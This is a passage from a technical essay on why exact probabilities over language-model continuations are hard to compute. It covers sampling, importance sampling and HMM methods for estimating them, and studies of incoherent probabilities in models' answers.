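P(token | prefix, A) = P(token | prefix) × P(A | prefix and token) / P(A | prefix)

Each of the two probabilities of A is a continuation mass, which is the total probability of the continuations that satisfy the condition. In the original two-letter language, if A is the event that the second letter is "a", the formula again gives a probability of 0.79 that the first letter is "a".

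A program without the continuation masses might let the model write the first letter as usual and then force the second to be "a". Every text would satisfy the condition, but 60% would be "aa" and 40% "ba", instead of the correct 79% and 21%. Pachet and Roy call such distortions hidden biases and argue that practical systems for writing under constraints usually have them.

They also suggest that their result explains why language models often miss by one syllable when asked for a line of exactly twelve. This is less convincing, because the request is part of the prompt, and conditioning on a prompt is exact. If the model writes eleven syllables, its distribution after that prompt gives some probability to eleven-syllable lines. To write only twelve-syllable lines, it would need next-token probabilities that already reflect which words leave room for a suitable ending. These may be hard for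 a network to estimate, but a miscount has simpler explanations too, such as an error in how many syllables the model assigns to a word.

For some texts, no efficient model can learn the right conditional probabilities. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example based on factoring. A program can easily produce texts that state the product of two large primes and then the primes, because it can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then work out its factors. If this is infeasible for almost all products of large random primes, as cryptographers assume, then the distribution of any efficient left-to-right model is almost completely different from the true one once the numbers are long enough.

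If we reverse the order, so that the model writes two random numbers and then their product, the conditionals are easy because the model only has to multiply. But filling the gaps in "__ × __ = 3551" means finding 53 and 67, and with large primes this is the factoring problem again. Factoring seems to be hard for almost all such products, so conditioning on later text can be hard in typical cases as well as in rare ones.

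### Exact values, worst cases and a family of models

Pachet and Roy's theorem concerns exact probabilities. With m variables, recovering the count from the probability requires an error smaller than half of 1/2^m, or about 4 × 10^-31 for 100 variables. A useful estimate of the chance of a recession doesn't need that much precision, and sampling can roughly estimate many such probabilities.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. It implies that no method is quick for every formula, unless every problem in #P has a quick solution. Many individual formulas are still easy. For example, "v₁ and v₂ and … and v₁₀₀" has a hundred variables, but the only assignment that satisfies it is the one that makes them all true.

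Finally, the proof constructs a new model for each formula, whereas a user of ChatGPT or Claude works with a model whose weights are fixed. A single model could handle every formula if the formula were in the prompt. The model would write m random bits and end the text immediately if those bits satisfied the formula. A transformer would have to check this during the single pass through its layers that produces the next token.

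A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in one pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the known limits in terms of circuits. If the network stores its numbers with constant precision, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of levels can compute anything a single pass can. If the precision grows slowly with the length of the text, the circuit also needs gates that count. Pachet and Roy allow any next-token rule that takes polynomial time, which probably includes many that a transformer can't compute in one pass. But their construction needs only an OR within each bracket, then an AND over all the brackets, which is well within the limits.

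The fact that a task falls within these limits does not prove that a transformer can do it. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) constructs a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any circuit with d levels written in its input. The construction uses simplified attention and hand-picked weights, and it lets tokens attend to later tokens, which the models behind chatbots do not allow. Attending to later tokens is probably not essential, since *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs transformers that write from left to right and process all the brackets of a formula in parallel. An idealised transformer with the formula in its prompt could therefore very probably do what the proof requires, though a trained model might not follow such a prompt reliably.

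The transformers in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* can also write out a search to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. For p variables, this takes up to p × 2^(p+1) steps, which is 48 for three variables and about 42 million for 20. No transformer could avoid this work by directly outputting the exact probability for every formula. A single pass through the network is a quick computation, so such a transformer would be a quick way to count satisfying assignments.

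### What happens with ordinary text

A sum that is #P-hard in theory can be easy in practice, and one example is the sum over ways to split a text into tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. The full probability of a text is therefore a sum over all the ways to split it, and multiplying the token probabilities along the standard split gives only one term. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own abstract has more than 10^267 possible splits.

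Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard, with a construction similar to Pachet and Roy's. The string begins with "abc" repeated once for each variable. Each repetition can be split into "a" and "bc", which makes its variable true, or into "ab" and "c", which makes it false. Pachet and Roy's model requires probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the last layer of a language model never gives a token. Geh and colleagues instead use probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that one can still work out the exact count.

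In ordinary text, the standard split usually has nearly all the probability. Geh and colleagues estimated the sum over all splits for many strings, and it was never meaningfully higher than the standard split's probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that ignoring the other splits changed the logarithm of the probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for texts with long, complex words. There are odd exceptions, such as the string "Hypnopaturist", for which Geh and colleagues found that one non-standard split had 99.5% of the probability and the standard split only 0.04%.

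Sums over continuations usually lack a dominant term. The probability that a diary mentions rain, for example, is spread over a vast number of possible diaries, none of which is likely on its own. The sum is difficult to compute for ordinary text because it has so many terms and no known shortcut. The hardness proofs rely on artificial formulas and don't cover ordinary text, so a shortcut might still exist for the kinds of texts that people write and the questions they ask about them.

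### The same problem in Bayesian networks

Exact sums were a problem for artificial intelligence long before large language models. A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, "rain" and "sprinkler" might both have arrows to "wet grass". Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability that all the variables have a particular set of values, much as the chain rule gives the probability of a text.

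In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that computing the probability of a single variable in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Dan Roth later proved that the same problem is #P-hard. Ahmed and colleagues cite Roth's 1993 paper for the claim that computing the probability that a text ends in "love" is intractable.

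We can build a network from the formula used earlier. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be independent coin tosses. Add one variable that is true when "v₁ or v₂" holds, another that is true when "not v₁ or v₃" holds, and a final one that is true when both of these are true. The final variable is true with probability 4/8 = 0.5, the same as in Pachet and Roy's model. For any formula over m coin tosses, this probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m.

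Summing is also easy for some Bayesian networks. Dynamic programming works if the variables form a single chain, which makes the network a Markov chain, or if the network is shaped like a tree. The formula's network is not a tree, because v₁ affects the final variable along two paths. With many such overlaps, a program has to keep track of combinations of the variables' values, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

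## How well can the sum be estimated?

Sampling replaces the sum over all continuations with a count. To estimate the probability that a news report dated 2028 mentions a recession, we can have the model write n continuations of the report's opening and compute the share that mention one. This rollout frequency is correct on average. If the event has probability p under the model, the typical size of the error is the standard error,

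√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.16 / 1,000), or about 0.013. The number of possible continuations does not appear in the formula, so the estimate is as accurate with 10^94 of them as with four.

Rare events are harder to estimate, because an error of 0.013 is useless if the probability is one in a million. For small p, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np). Reducing it to 10% requires np = 100, which means the event must occur about a hundred times in the sample. For a one-in-a-million event, that takes 10^8 continuations. If an event never occurs in n samples, its probability is probably below 3/n, since an event with probability 3/n would have about a 5% chance of never appearing.

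Sampling therefore does not contradict the hardness proof. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, the text in Pachet and Roy's construction ends early with probability 2^−100, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible number of samples.

### One set of samples, one label each

Frequencies counted on the same set of continuations are coherent if each continuation gets exactly one label, such as "recession", "growth" or "neither". The frequencies then sum to exactly 1, even with only ten continuations.

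If we draw a fresh set of continuations for each question, sampling noise can keep the shares from summing to exactly 1. With p = 0.2 and two separate sets of 1,000, the sum of the frequencies of "recession" and "no recession" would differ from 1 by about 0.014 on average, and larger sets would reduce this difference. For Qwen's first-token readout, the average difference was 0.293.

Something has to assign the labels, and usually this is another language model. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) includes this judge in the definition of an outcome's probability. For a prompt x, possible outputs y and an interpretation z, this gives

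P(z | x) = Σ p(y | x) × p(z | x, y), over all outputs y.

A judge's mistakes matter most for rare events. If 0.1% of the texts describe the event, and the judge recognises all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the measured frequency is about 1.1%, eleven times too high. Drawing more samples does not correct this error. A judge that answers separate questions about the same text may also label the text both as mentioning a recession and as not mentioning one, so the estimated probabilities can again be incoherent. Having the judge choose one label from a list prevents this.

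Even with perfect labels, the frequency describes the model's texts, not the economy. Boyd and colleagues give the same caveat about their own estimates.

### Importance sampling

When an event is rare, it happens in almost none of the samples. Importance sampling draws texts from another distribution q, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It gives each text y in which the event happens the weight p(y)/q(y), and every other text zero. The average weight estimates the event's probability. A text that the proposal makes three times as likely counts a third as much, so the estimate is still correct on average.

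In 2022, Boyd and colleagues built a proposal from the language model. At each step, their program removes the tokens that would violate the condition and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the two-letter language, if the condition is that the second letter is a, this has the same effect as forcing the last letter, so 60% of the sampled texts are "aa" and 40% are "ba". The weights correct for these wrong proportions. The weight of "aa" is 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5 and that of "ba" is 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, so the average weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, the correct marginal.

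The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.0216 for one of these weights and 0.2356 for one text in a plain count, so importance sampling needs about one eleventh as many samples here for the same accuracy. With this proposal, the variance can never be higher than for a plain count. Each weight w is a product of probabilities, so w is at most 1 and w² is at most w. Since the average of w is p, the average of w² is at most p, and the variance is at most p − p², the variance for one text in a plain count.

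Other proposals can do worse than counting, because a text that the proposal makes far too rare gets an enormous weight when it appears. Re and colleagues prove that the best proposal assigns each text its probability conditional on the event, which in the example is 79% for "aa" and 21% for "ba". Both weights are then 0.38, and a single sample gives the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the 0.38.

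### Beam search and the hybrid

Beam search adds up the probabilities of particular texts. It extends a limited number of partial texts one token at a time, keeping the most probable and discarding the rest. The total is a lower bound because it leaves out any probability the discarded texts would add. In the two-letter language, a beam search that keeps only one text finds "aa" and returns 0.30 instead of 0.38. The bound is close if a few texts have most of the probability.

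Boyd and colleagues combined the two methods. They keep the exact total from beam search and use importance sampling to estimate what the discarded texts would add. In the example, that is the 0.08 for "ba".

They tested all three methods on LSTMs, an older type of neural network, trained on sequences of product reviews, app use, online course activity and the letters of Shakespeare's works. The task was to estimate the probability that a given item first appears K steps ahead, for K from 3 to 11. Every method could evaluate the network the same number of times. The hybrid had the lowest median error on all four datasets, while beam search's error grew rapidly with K on three of them. For K above 4, exact sums required too much computation, so the reference values were themselves estimates from long importance-sampling runs.

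They also tested GPT-2 on questions about tokens three and four steps ahead. At four steps (K = 4), with a budget of roughly 1,000 network evaluations, the median error was 82% of the correct value for beam search and 13% for importance sampling. GPT-2 spreads its probability over so many continuations that the ones beam search keeps make up only a small part of the total. On the other datasets, importance sampling's advantage over plain counting shrank as K grew.

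### Events without a list of allowed tokens

The proposal in these experiments requires a list of allowed tokens for each position. No such list exists for "the reply is harmful" or "the report describes a recession", because a text can fit either description in countless ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates its proposal by changing the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, then weights the replies by their probability under the original model. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 replies sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

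Another approach keeps the original model but changes which partial texts it continues. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift the sampling budget towards prefixes that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the model's internal representations. Methods of this kind split a prefix's weight among its copies, so copying it does not inflate the estimate. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

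Counting an event and its complement in the same set of samples gives estimates that sum to exactly 1. These methods generally lose that property when each event gets its own proposal, because the two estimates then have separate errors.

### Using the tokens that were not chosen

At every step, a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, but a plain count uses only the token that the program happened to pick. Re and colleagues use the others too. Their method requires a potential, which is a function φ that guesses the event's probability from the text so far. For a complete text, φ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The estimate from one sampled text is

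φ(empty text) + Σ [average of φ over the possible next tokens − φ(prefix)], over all prefixes of the text.

Suppose the event is again that the second letter is a, and the potential is 0.45 after an a and 0.25 after a b, where the correct values are 0.5 and 0.2. The average guess over the possible first letters is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.37, and φ(empty text) cancels. If the program samples an a, the model then gives the event a probability of 0.5, which is 0.05 above the guess, so the estimate is 0.37 + 0.05 = 0.42. If it samples a b, the estimate is 0.37 − 0.05 = 0.32. The average estimate is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.38.

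The table shows what happens with other guesses.

| Guess after a | Guess after b | Estimate if the text starts with a | Estimate if it starts with b | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | Plain count | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.2356 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0216 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.0024 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.4056 |

The average is 0.38 in every row, so even a bad guess does not bias the result. But a bad guess can make the variance higher than that of a plain count, as in the last row. Re and colleagues guard against this by mixing the estimate with the plain count in the proportion that minimises the variance. Perfect guesses would reduce the variance to zero, but they would have to equal the continuation masses, which we can't compute.

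The method helps more when it is easier to guess well. The largest gains came in estimating how often particular phrases appear in text from GPT-2. At each position in a sampled text, the chain rule gives the probability that the phrase comes next, so even texts that never contain the phrase contribute to the estimate. With 4,000 samples, the standard error was at most 20% of the estimated frequency for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% for plain counting. The comparison of computation was reliable enough to report for 3,700 phrases, and for half of these the method needed at most about 1.2% of the computation that counting needed for the same variance. The method also produced estimates for some phrases of seven or more tokens that never appeared in four million texts.

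For events that depend on the whole text, the gains were much smaller. One experiment estimated how likely a small story-writing model is to produce texts at each of 64 levels of readability. The potentials, which were statistical models trained on sampled prefixes and their outcomes, reduced the median variance of an existing importance-sampling method by 12%. This was still equivalent to adding about 900,000 stories to the 6.68 million generated in the original experiment. In another experiment, on whether a detector would recognise a hidden watermark in a text, the median reduction was 36%. A news report forecasting a recession is more like these events than like the appearance of a fixed phrase.

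### Models that can sum exactly

One can also replace the language model with a simpler model whose sums are easy to compute, such as a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through this state, so dynamic programming can sum over all continuations.

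An HMM's estimates can be inaccurate because it represents the prefix poorly. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, trained an HMM to imitate GPT-2 Large and gave it a sentence about someone being fired "after just one". Its predictions for the next word were almost the same whether the person was a coach or an employee, although "season" is much more likely for a coach.

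In their solution, the language model processes the prefix, and a small additional layer converts its internal representation into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM then computes the event's probability from each state. Suppose the prefix gives one state a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the probability that the text will mention rain is 0.6 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The event's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The probabilities from each state don't depend on the prefix, so the program can calculate them once, working backwards from the end of the text, and reuse them at every step.

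This reduced perplexity on continuations by 10–15% compared with standard HMMs, with the largest improvement for the next few tokens. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also used the model to guide GPT-2's writing. When the text had to contain certain keywords, it always did, as it had with a standard HMM, but the quality of the writing improved. In a test of toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.254 to 0.015 while generation took only 14% longer, though a standard HMM had already achieved 0.016.

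None of these experiments measured the error in the event probabilities. Guiding a text away from toxic language only requires recognising which next tokens are riskier, so the probabilities could be quite wrong and still work well.

The simplicity that makes an HMM's sums easy also limits its accuracy. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information a prefix can provide about the continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. One HMM they tested had 16,384 states, which allows 14 bits. Identifying one token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary takes almost 16 bits, so this HMM could not reliably store even one such token. A transformer can repeat a name that appeared several pages earlier. Adding states helps, but in a standard HMM the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states.

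For a given prefix, the HMM's answers all come from one distribution, so they are coherent with each other. They may still be wrong about the language model, and unlike with sampling, running the calculation for longer does not reduce this error. Using the HMM's answers as a potential would combine the advantages of both methods, since sampling would then correct the HMM's errors on average.

### Do stated probabilities match a model's own frequencies?

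A language model could in principle report a probability that matches the frequency in its own samples. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models to state probabilities for real events. It also asked them ten times for a yes or no and took the share of "yes" answers. The shares were clearly less accurate than the stated probabilities, and using them had a mixed effect on calibration.

This is what we would expect from a model that gives the more likely answer each time, as Wagner and Abend argue a well-trained one should. Models seem to have trouble varying their answers even on request. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models to answer "1" with a given probability. As the requested probability rose, the models switched from one answer to the other in something close to a single step. The share of "yes" answers is therefore a poor substitute for counting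 events in longer texts, where the model is not choosing a best answer to the question.

In one task from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a model saw a prompt and had to state the probability that its reply would have a certain feature, such as using one of Python's built-in functions. The researchers compared this number with the share of the model's sampled replies that had the feature. In an example they chose to illustrate failure, Claude Opus 4.7 stated 0.92, but only one of its five replies had the feature.

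The score for each question is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the frequency. Six frontier models averaged 0.767, and rewording the question changed this by no more than 0.003. This is a poor result, because a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5 and so would score at least 0.75. An average of 0.767 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.48, although some of that may come from replies in the wrong format, which count as a difference of 1. Noise in the frequencies can explain only a small part, since with five replies per question it adds at most 0.05 to the average squared difference of 0.233.

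A model that could read off its own distribution should predict its own behaviour better than other models can. Zeng and colleagues did not find this consistently. They trained models on a related task, predicting how often a change to the prompt would alter the answer. After training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Training improved the models' predictions, but much of what they learned may be general knowledge of how language models behave.

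Models also have difficulty describing the range of answers they would give. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 16 models factual questions and had them summarise all the answers they considered possible and how likely each was. A second model then used the summary to guess missing words in fresh answers, and the researchers compared its guesses with those it made after reading 50 sampled answers. Summaries written in one go were not consistently better than the single most likely answer. Reasoning about the alternatives first did not solve the problem. For 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5-72B's summary listed several answers when the samples contained only one.

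Giving the model 20 of its own sampled answers to summarise worked better for almost every model. It took 4.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 1.6 for a single answer.

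## What causes the incoherence, and what reduces it?

The difficulty of summing over continuations does not explain why a model gives incoherent probabilities for a statement and its negation. A model that cannot compute the probability of rain next week has to guess, and separate guesses for "it will rain" and "it will not rain" may not add up to 1. But the model needs to guess only once, because it can subtract the first number from 1 to get the second. The two numbers will then be coherent even if the first is a poor estimate of an intractable sum.

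Keeping probabilities coherent across a larger set of statements takes little more work. As with rollouts, a forecaster who imagined ten scenarios for next year and used the same ten to answer every question would be coherent, even if the answers were wrong. Intractable sums therefore limit the accuracy of probabilities estimated with little computation, but they don't prevent those probabilities from being coherent.

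The difficulty of summing over continuations may still contribute to incoherence when an event depends on many steps, such as a share price passing a certain level at any time next year. A model then needs a shortcut, and if it uses different shortcuts for different questions, its answers may be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar's multi-day questions do not test this, because their longest sequences covered four days with four ranges each. That makes 256 possible outcomes, few enough to add up their probabilities exactly.

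### Noise, readout and wording

Random variation between answers explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the stock-market questions, and noise accounted for only about a fifth of Jev's negation error.

The readout matters more. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions on the same questions, and other experiments found a similar problem inside the network. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares what probes can decode from a model's internal activations with the model's answers. The probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly, but two base models, trained only to predict text, used this information poorly. The paper's measure, d′, is the number of standard deviations between a model's typical answers to true and to false statements, with a maximum of 4.54 in this test. The OLMo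 2 base model scored 0.80 and the Apertus base model scored −0.88, so Apertus tended to rate false negated statements as truer than true ones. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, fixed this problem. However, the test used settled facts, and chatbots still give incoherent probabilities when they are unsure.

The word a model must use to give its answer also affects its verdicts. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested models on judging whether answers were correct, varying which reply meant "correct". Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts scored 0.754 against the true labels when that reply was "0", but only 0.479, about chance, when it was "No". The larger Qwen2.5-14B was less affected, scoring 0.838 with "0" and 0.802 with "No".

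Dragonevskiy measured the combined effect of wording and readout by asking small models about the same statements in two formats, a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. If the model's probabilities are used as prices for bets, a bookmaker can buy a bet in the cheaper format and sell it in the other, for a guaranteed profit of half the price difference per unit staked. The average profit was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version and 0.064 for the 7B. For 13% of the statements, the 7B model's two probabilities differed by more than 0.5.

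That model contradicted itself mostly on certain topics. The median profit from bets on negations and paraphrases was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5, but zero for capital cities. Wording seems to affect the model's answer mainly when it doesn't know the correct one.

Some apparent contradictions come from errors in the experiment. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because one answer option, a Cyrillic letter, was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. Results from a format with numbered options barely correlated with those from the other two formats.

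### Contradictory training text

Language models learn from authors who disagree. Suppose half the authors in a collection of texts assert that a certain diet works and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it 30% of the time. If a question is formal, the probability that the answer comes from someone who believes in the diet is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

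For an informal question it is 0.3. A model that matches the texts perfectly therefore gives the same claim two different probabilities. A bookmaker can use the difference to gain 0.20 per unit staked, whether or not the diet works.

Dragonevskiy proves this for any correlation between style and opinion. More data or a larger model cannot help, because the model in the proof already predicts the texts perfectly. As with the two questions about rain, the style is evidence about who is writing, and Dragonevskiy accepts that using it to predict text is not a mistake. He objects that a chatbot's user chooses a style freely, so the style carries no evidence about the diet. Training on next-token prediction never compares the answers to the two questions, so nothing in that training makes them agree.

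Whether incoherence counts as a fault depends on how the model was trained. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only on text has no beliefs in the proper sense, because its internal states are correct if they predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Coherence norms for beliefs therefore don't apply to it. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard of correctness for those states, and the norms then apply.

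An older experiment suggests that models can be incoherent even when their training texts are consistent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained T5 models, an early type of transformer, from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences only state that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. The language has a simple logic, in which a comes before c if a comes before b and b comes before c. The training texts were consistent, but the models' degrees of belief were incoherent afterwards.

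Betz and Richardson draw a possible explanation from voting theory. Texts can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. If three authors rank the objects abc, bca and cab, then two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so the majority view is circular. Probabilities of 2/3 for each claim are coherent, since an equal mixture of the three rankings produces them. But a model that always gives the more likely answer will assert all three claims, which can't all be true. This voting paradox therefore explains incoherent probabilities only if something in the model or the readout pushes them towards 0 and 1.

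The models then trained on their own generated texts, which expressed their provisional beliefs. This gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent and more consistent with the logic of the language. The result comes from experiments, not a theorem, and may not carry over from a language with two relations to ordinary text.

### Answers given without reference to each other

Of the factors in the evidence, asking questions separately has the largest effect on incoherence. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about a stock at once, its contradictions almost disappeared. The network, topic and kind of readout were the same when the questions were asked separately, so none of these alone can explain the difference. In separate conversations, the model computes each answer anew, with no stored number for "it will rain" to keep the answers consistent. Wording, readout and irrelevant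 remarks about coffee can then shift each answer differently.

Asking all the questions together is a limited remedy, though. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the candidate answers can make its probabilities coherent by arithmetic. GPT-5 could do this in the election test by subtracting from 100. The numbers may still depend on which question comes first. The paper instead has the model invent rival answers, asks for its confidence in each separately, and uses the total to scale down its confidence in the original answer. This gave better calibration than showing all the candidates together, so the contradictions between separate answers contain information that is lost when the questions are asked together.

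### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

One can also leave the model alone and correct its answers afterwards. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, study projection, which replaces a set of probabilities with the closest coherent set. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.5 to not-A. A coherent pair has the form p and 1 − p, so we look for the p that minimises the total squared distance

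(p − 0.7)² + (1 − p − 0.5)²

The minimum is at p = 0.6, so the projection is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A. This subtracts half of the 0.2 excess from each probability.

Hess and Levine prove that there is exactly one closest coherent set for a wide class of distance measures, but different measures can choose different sets. Binary KL divergence, a measure based on logarithms, gives more weight to extreme probabilities than squared distance does. For 0.7 and 0.5, the difference is small: squared distance gives A a probability of 0.6, and KL divergence gives it 0.604. For 0.99 and 0.5, squared distance gives 0.745, while KL divergence gives 0.909. Which result is better depends on whether the 0.99 reflects real knowledge or a habit of overstatement, and we can't tell that from the two probabilities alone.

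Projection is guaranteed to improve the total Brier score whatever happens. The same guarantee holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credences. The distance measure used in the projection has to match the rule, as KL divergence matches the logarithmic score.

Projection can reduce a model's squared error while making more of its answers wrong. If a model gives a true statement 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another, projection changes both to 0.45. The total squared error falls from 0.65 to 0.605, but both answers are now below 0.5, where only one was before. When Dragonevskiy projected the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of two wordings of the same statement. If the contradictions were only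 random errors around sound estimates, one would expect both to improve.

### Checking many statements at once

Projection is easy for a pair of statements but can be infeasible for a large set. Deciding whether some distribution could produce a given set of probabilities for logically related statements is called probabilistic satisfiability, and it is NP-hard. For example, if the clauses "v₁ or v₂" and "not v₁ or v₃" from the earlier formula are each given a probability of 1, these probabilities are coherent exactly when some assignment makes both clauses true. A fast test for coherence would therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a satisfying assignment.

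Confirming that a set of probabilities is coherent is easier given a distribution that produces them. If n probabilities are coherent, a distribution over at most n + 1 atoms can produce them, even when there are 2¹⁰⁰ atoms to choose from. The hard part is finding those atoms, or showing that none will work. The problem is NP-complete and not harder because a distribution this small can be checked quickly.

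A practical compromise is to check only small groups of statements. Dragonevskiy considers bookmakers who can bet on at most k statements at a time. For a fixed k, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of statements, so a program can check them all. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Raising k can reveal more contradictions, as with the three dinner guests.

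This hardness result means no efficient system can be guaranteed to find every contradiction in a large set of statements, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. It doesn't explain the failures researchers have measured, most of which involve only two or three statements.

### Better calibration is a separate repair

Much work on models' confidence aims at calibration, which doesn't require coherence. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, even if it gives 0.6 to each of two mutually exclusive answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tests whether methods that improve calibration also remove contradictions.

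One study sampled 16 answers to each question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. It measured the model's confidence in each answer in three ways: a stated probability, a first-token readout of "True" against "False", and the answer's rollout frequency. The stated probabilities were nearly always close to 1, even for mutually exclusive answers, so their total for a single question differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Rollout frequencies for the same answers sum to 1 by construction.

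Extreme probabilities scored better on other checks. Some questions had two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first. A model that is certain of everything passes, because 1 × 1 = 1. Stated probabilities deviated from this rule by 0.060 on average and rollout frequencies by 0.257, although the frequencies were much better calibrated.

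In the paper's most prominent result, rollout frequencies broke a monotonicity rule on 31% of questions, meaning that the model was more confident about the whole question than about its second step when given the answer to the first. Matta and colleagues treat this as a contradiction because the second step alone should be easier. But the supplied answer can add information. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong director, a famous Frenchman, it may be confident that the answer is France. It can reasonably be less confident when the prompt says that the director is Jane Doe. A frequency from 16 samples also has a standard error of up to 0.125, so the 31% probably overstates the incoherence.

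The interventions had mixed effects. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 versus 0.365), but its deviation on two-step questions was 15% larger. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its two-step deviation from 0.244 to 0.144, but the gap between paraphrases barely fell, from 0.498 to 0.488. Improving calibration therefore doesn't remove violations, though the paper's conclusion that such interventions leave them unchanged is too strong.

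Matta and colleagues also increased the number of samples from 4 to 16 and found that calibration improved while the gaps between paraphrases grew by 16%. They take this as proof that the violations aren't sampling noise, but an artefact of small samples could produce the same pattern. With a single sample, the most common answer always has a frequency of 1, so the model looks overconfident and no two paraphrases can differ in that frequency. Taking more samples removes this distortion, so the calibration error falls and differences can appear.

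### Training against a bookmaker

Next-token training never compares a model's answers to related questions. One remedy, which Andrews proposed in August 2026, is to add a training term that does. A program would generate events with known logical relations, ask the model about each, and compute the arbitrage profit. Training would then penalise that profit, which requires no knowledge of what actually happened. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because two different characters need not agree. He would also count contradictions between paraphrases as violations.

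Andrews also describes similar penalties for inconsistent choices, such as purchases that no stable set of preferences could explain. He proves technical results about these penalties, for instance that one can be computed efficiently and is zero exactly when the choices are consistent, but the theorem behind the probability penalty is de Finetti's. Andrews did not run any training experiments.

Dragonevskiy did in September 2026, on small models. In his main experiment, training minimises

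task loss + 0.3 × arbitrage profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions. The profit comes from bets on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two formats. The last term, called the anchor, pulls the probability p towards t, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Statements about invented things have no anchor, because 0.5 is a reasonable probability for them.

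The table gives the profits for Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements that it did not see in training, with different parts of the formula switched on.

| | Before training | Task only | Task and anchor | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, average profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

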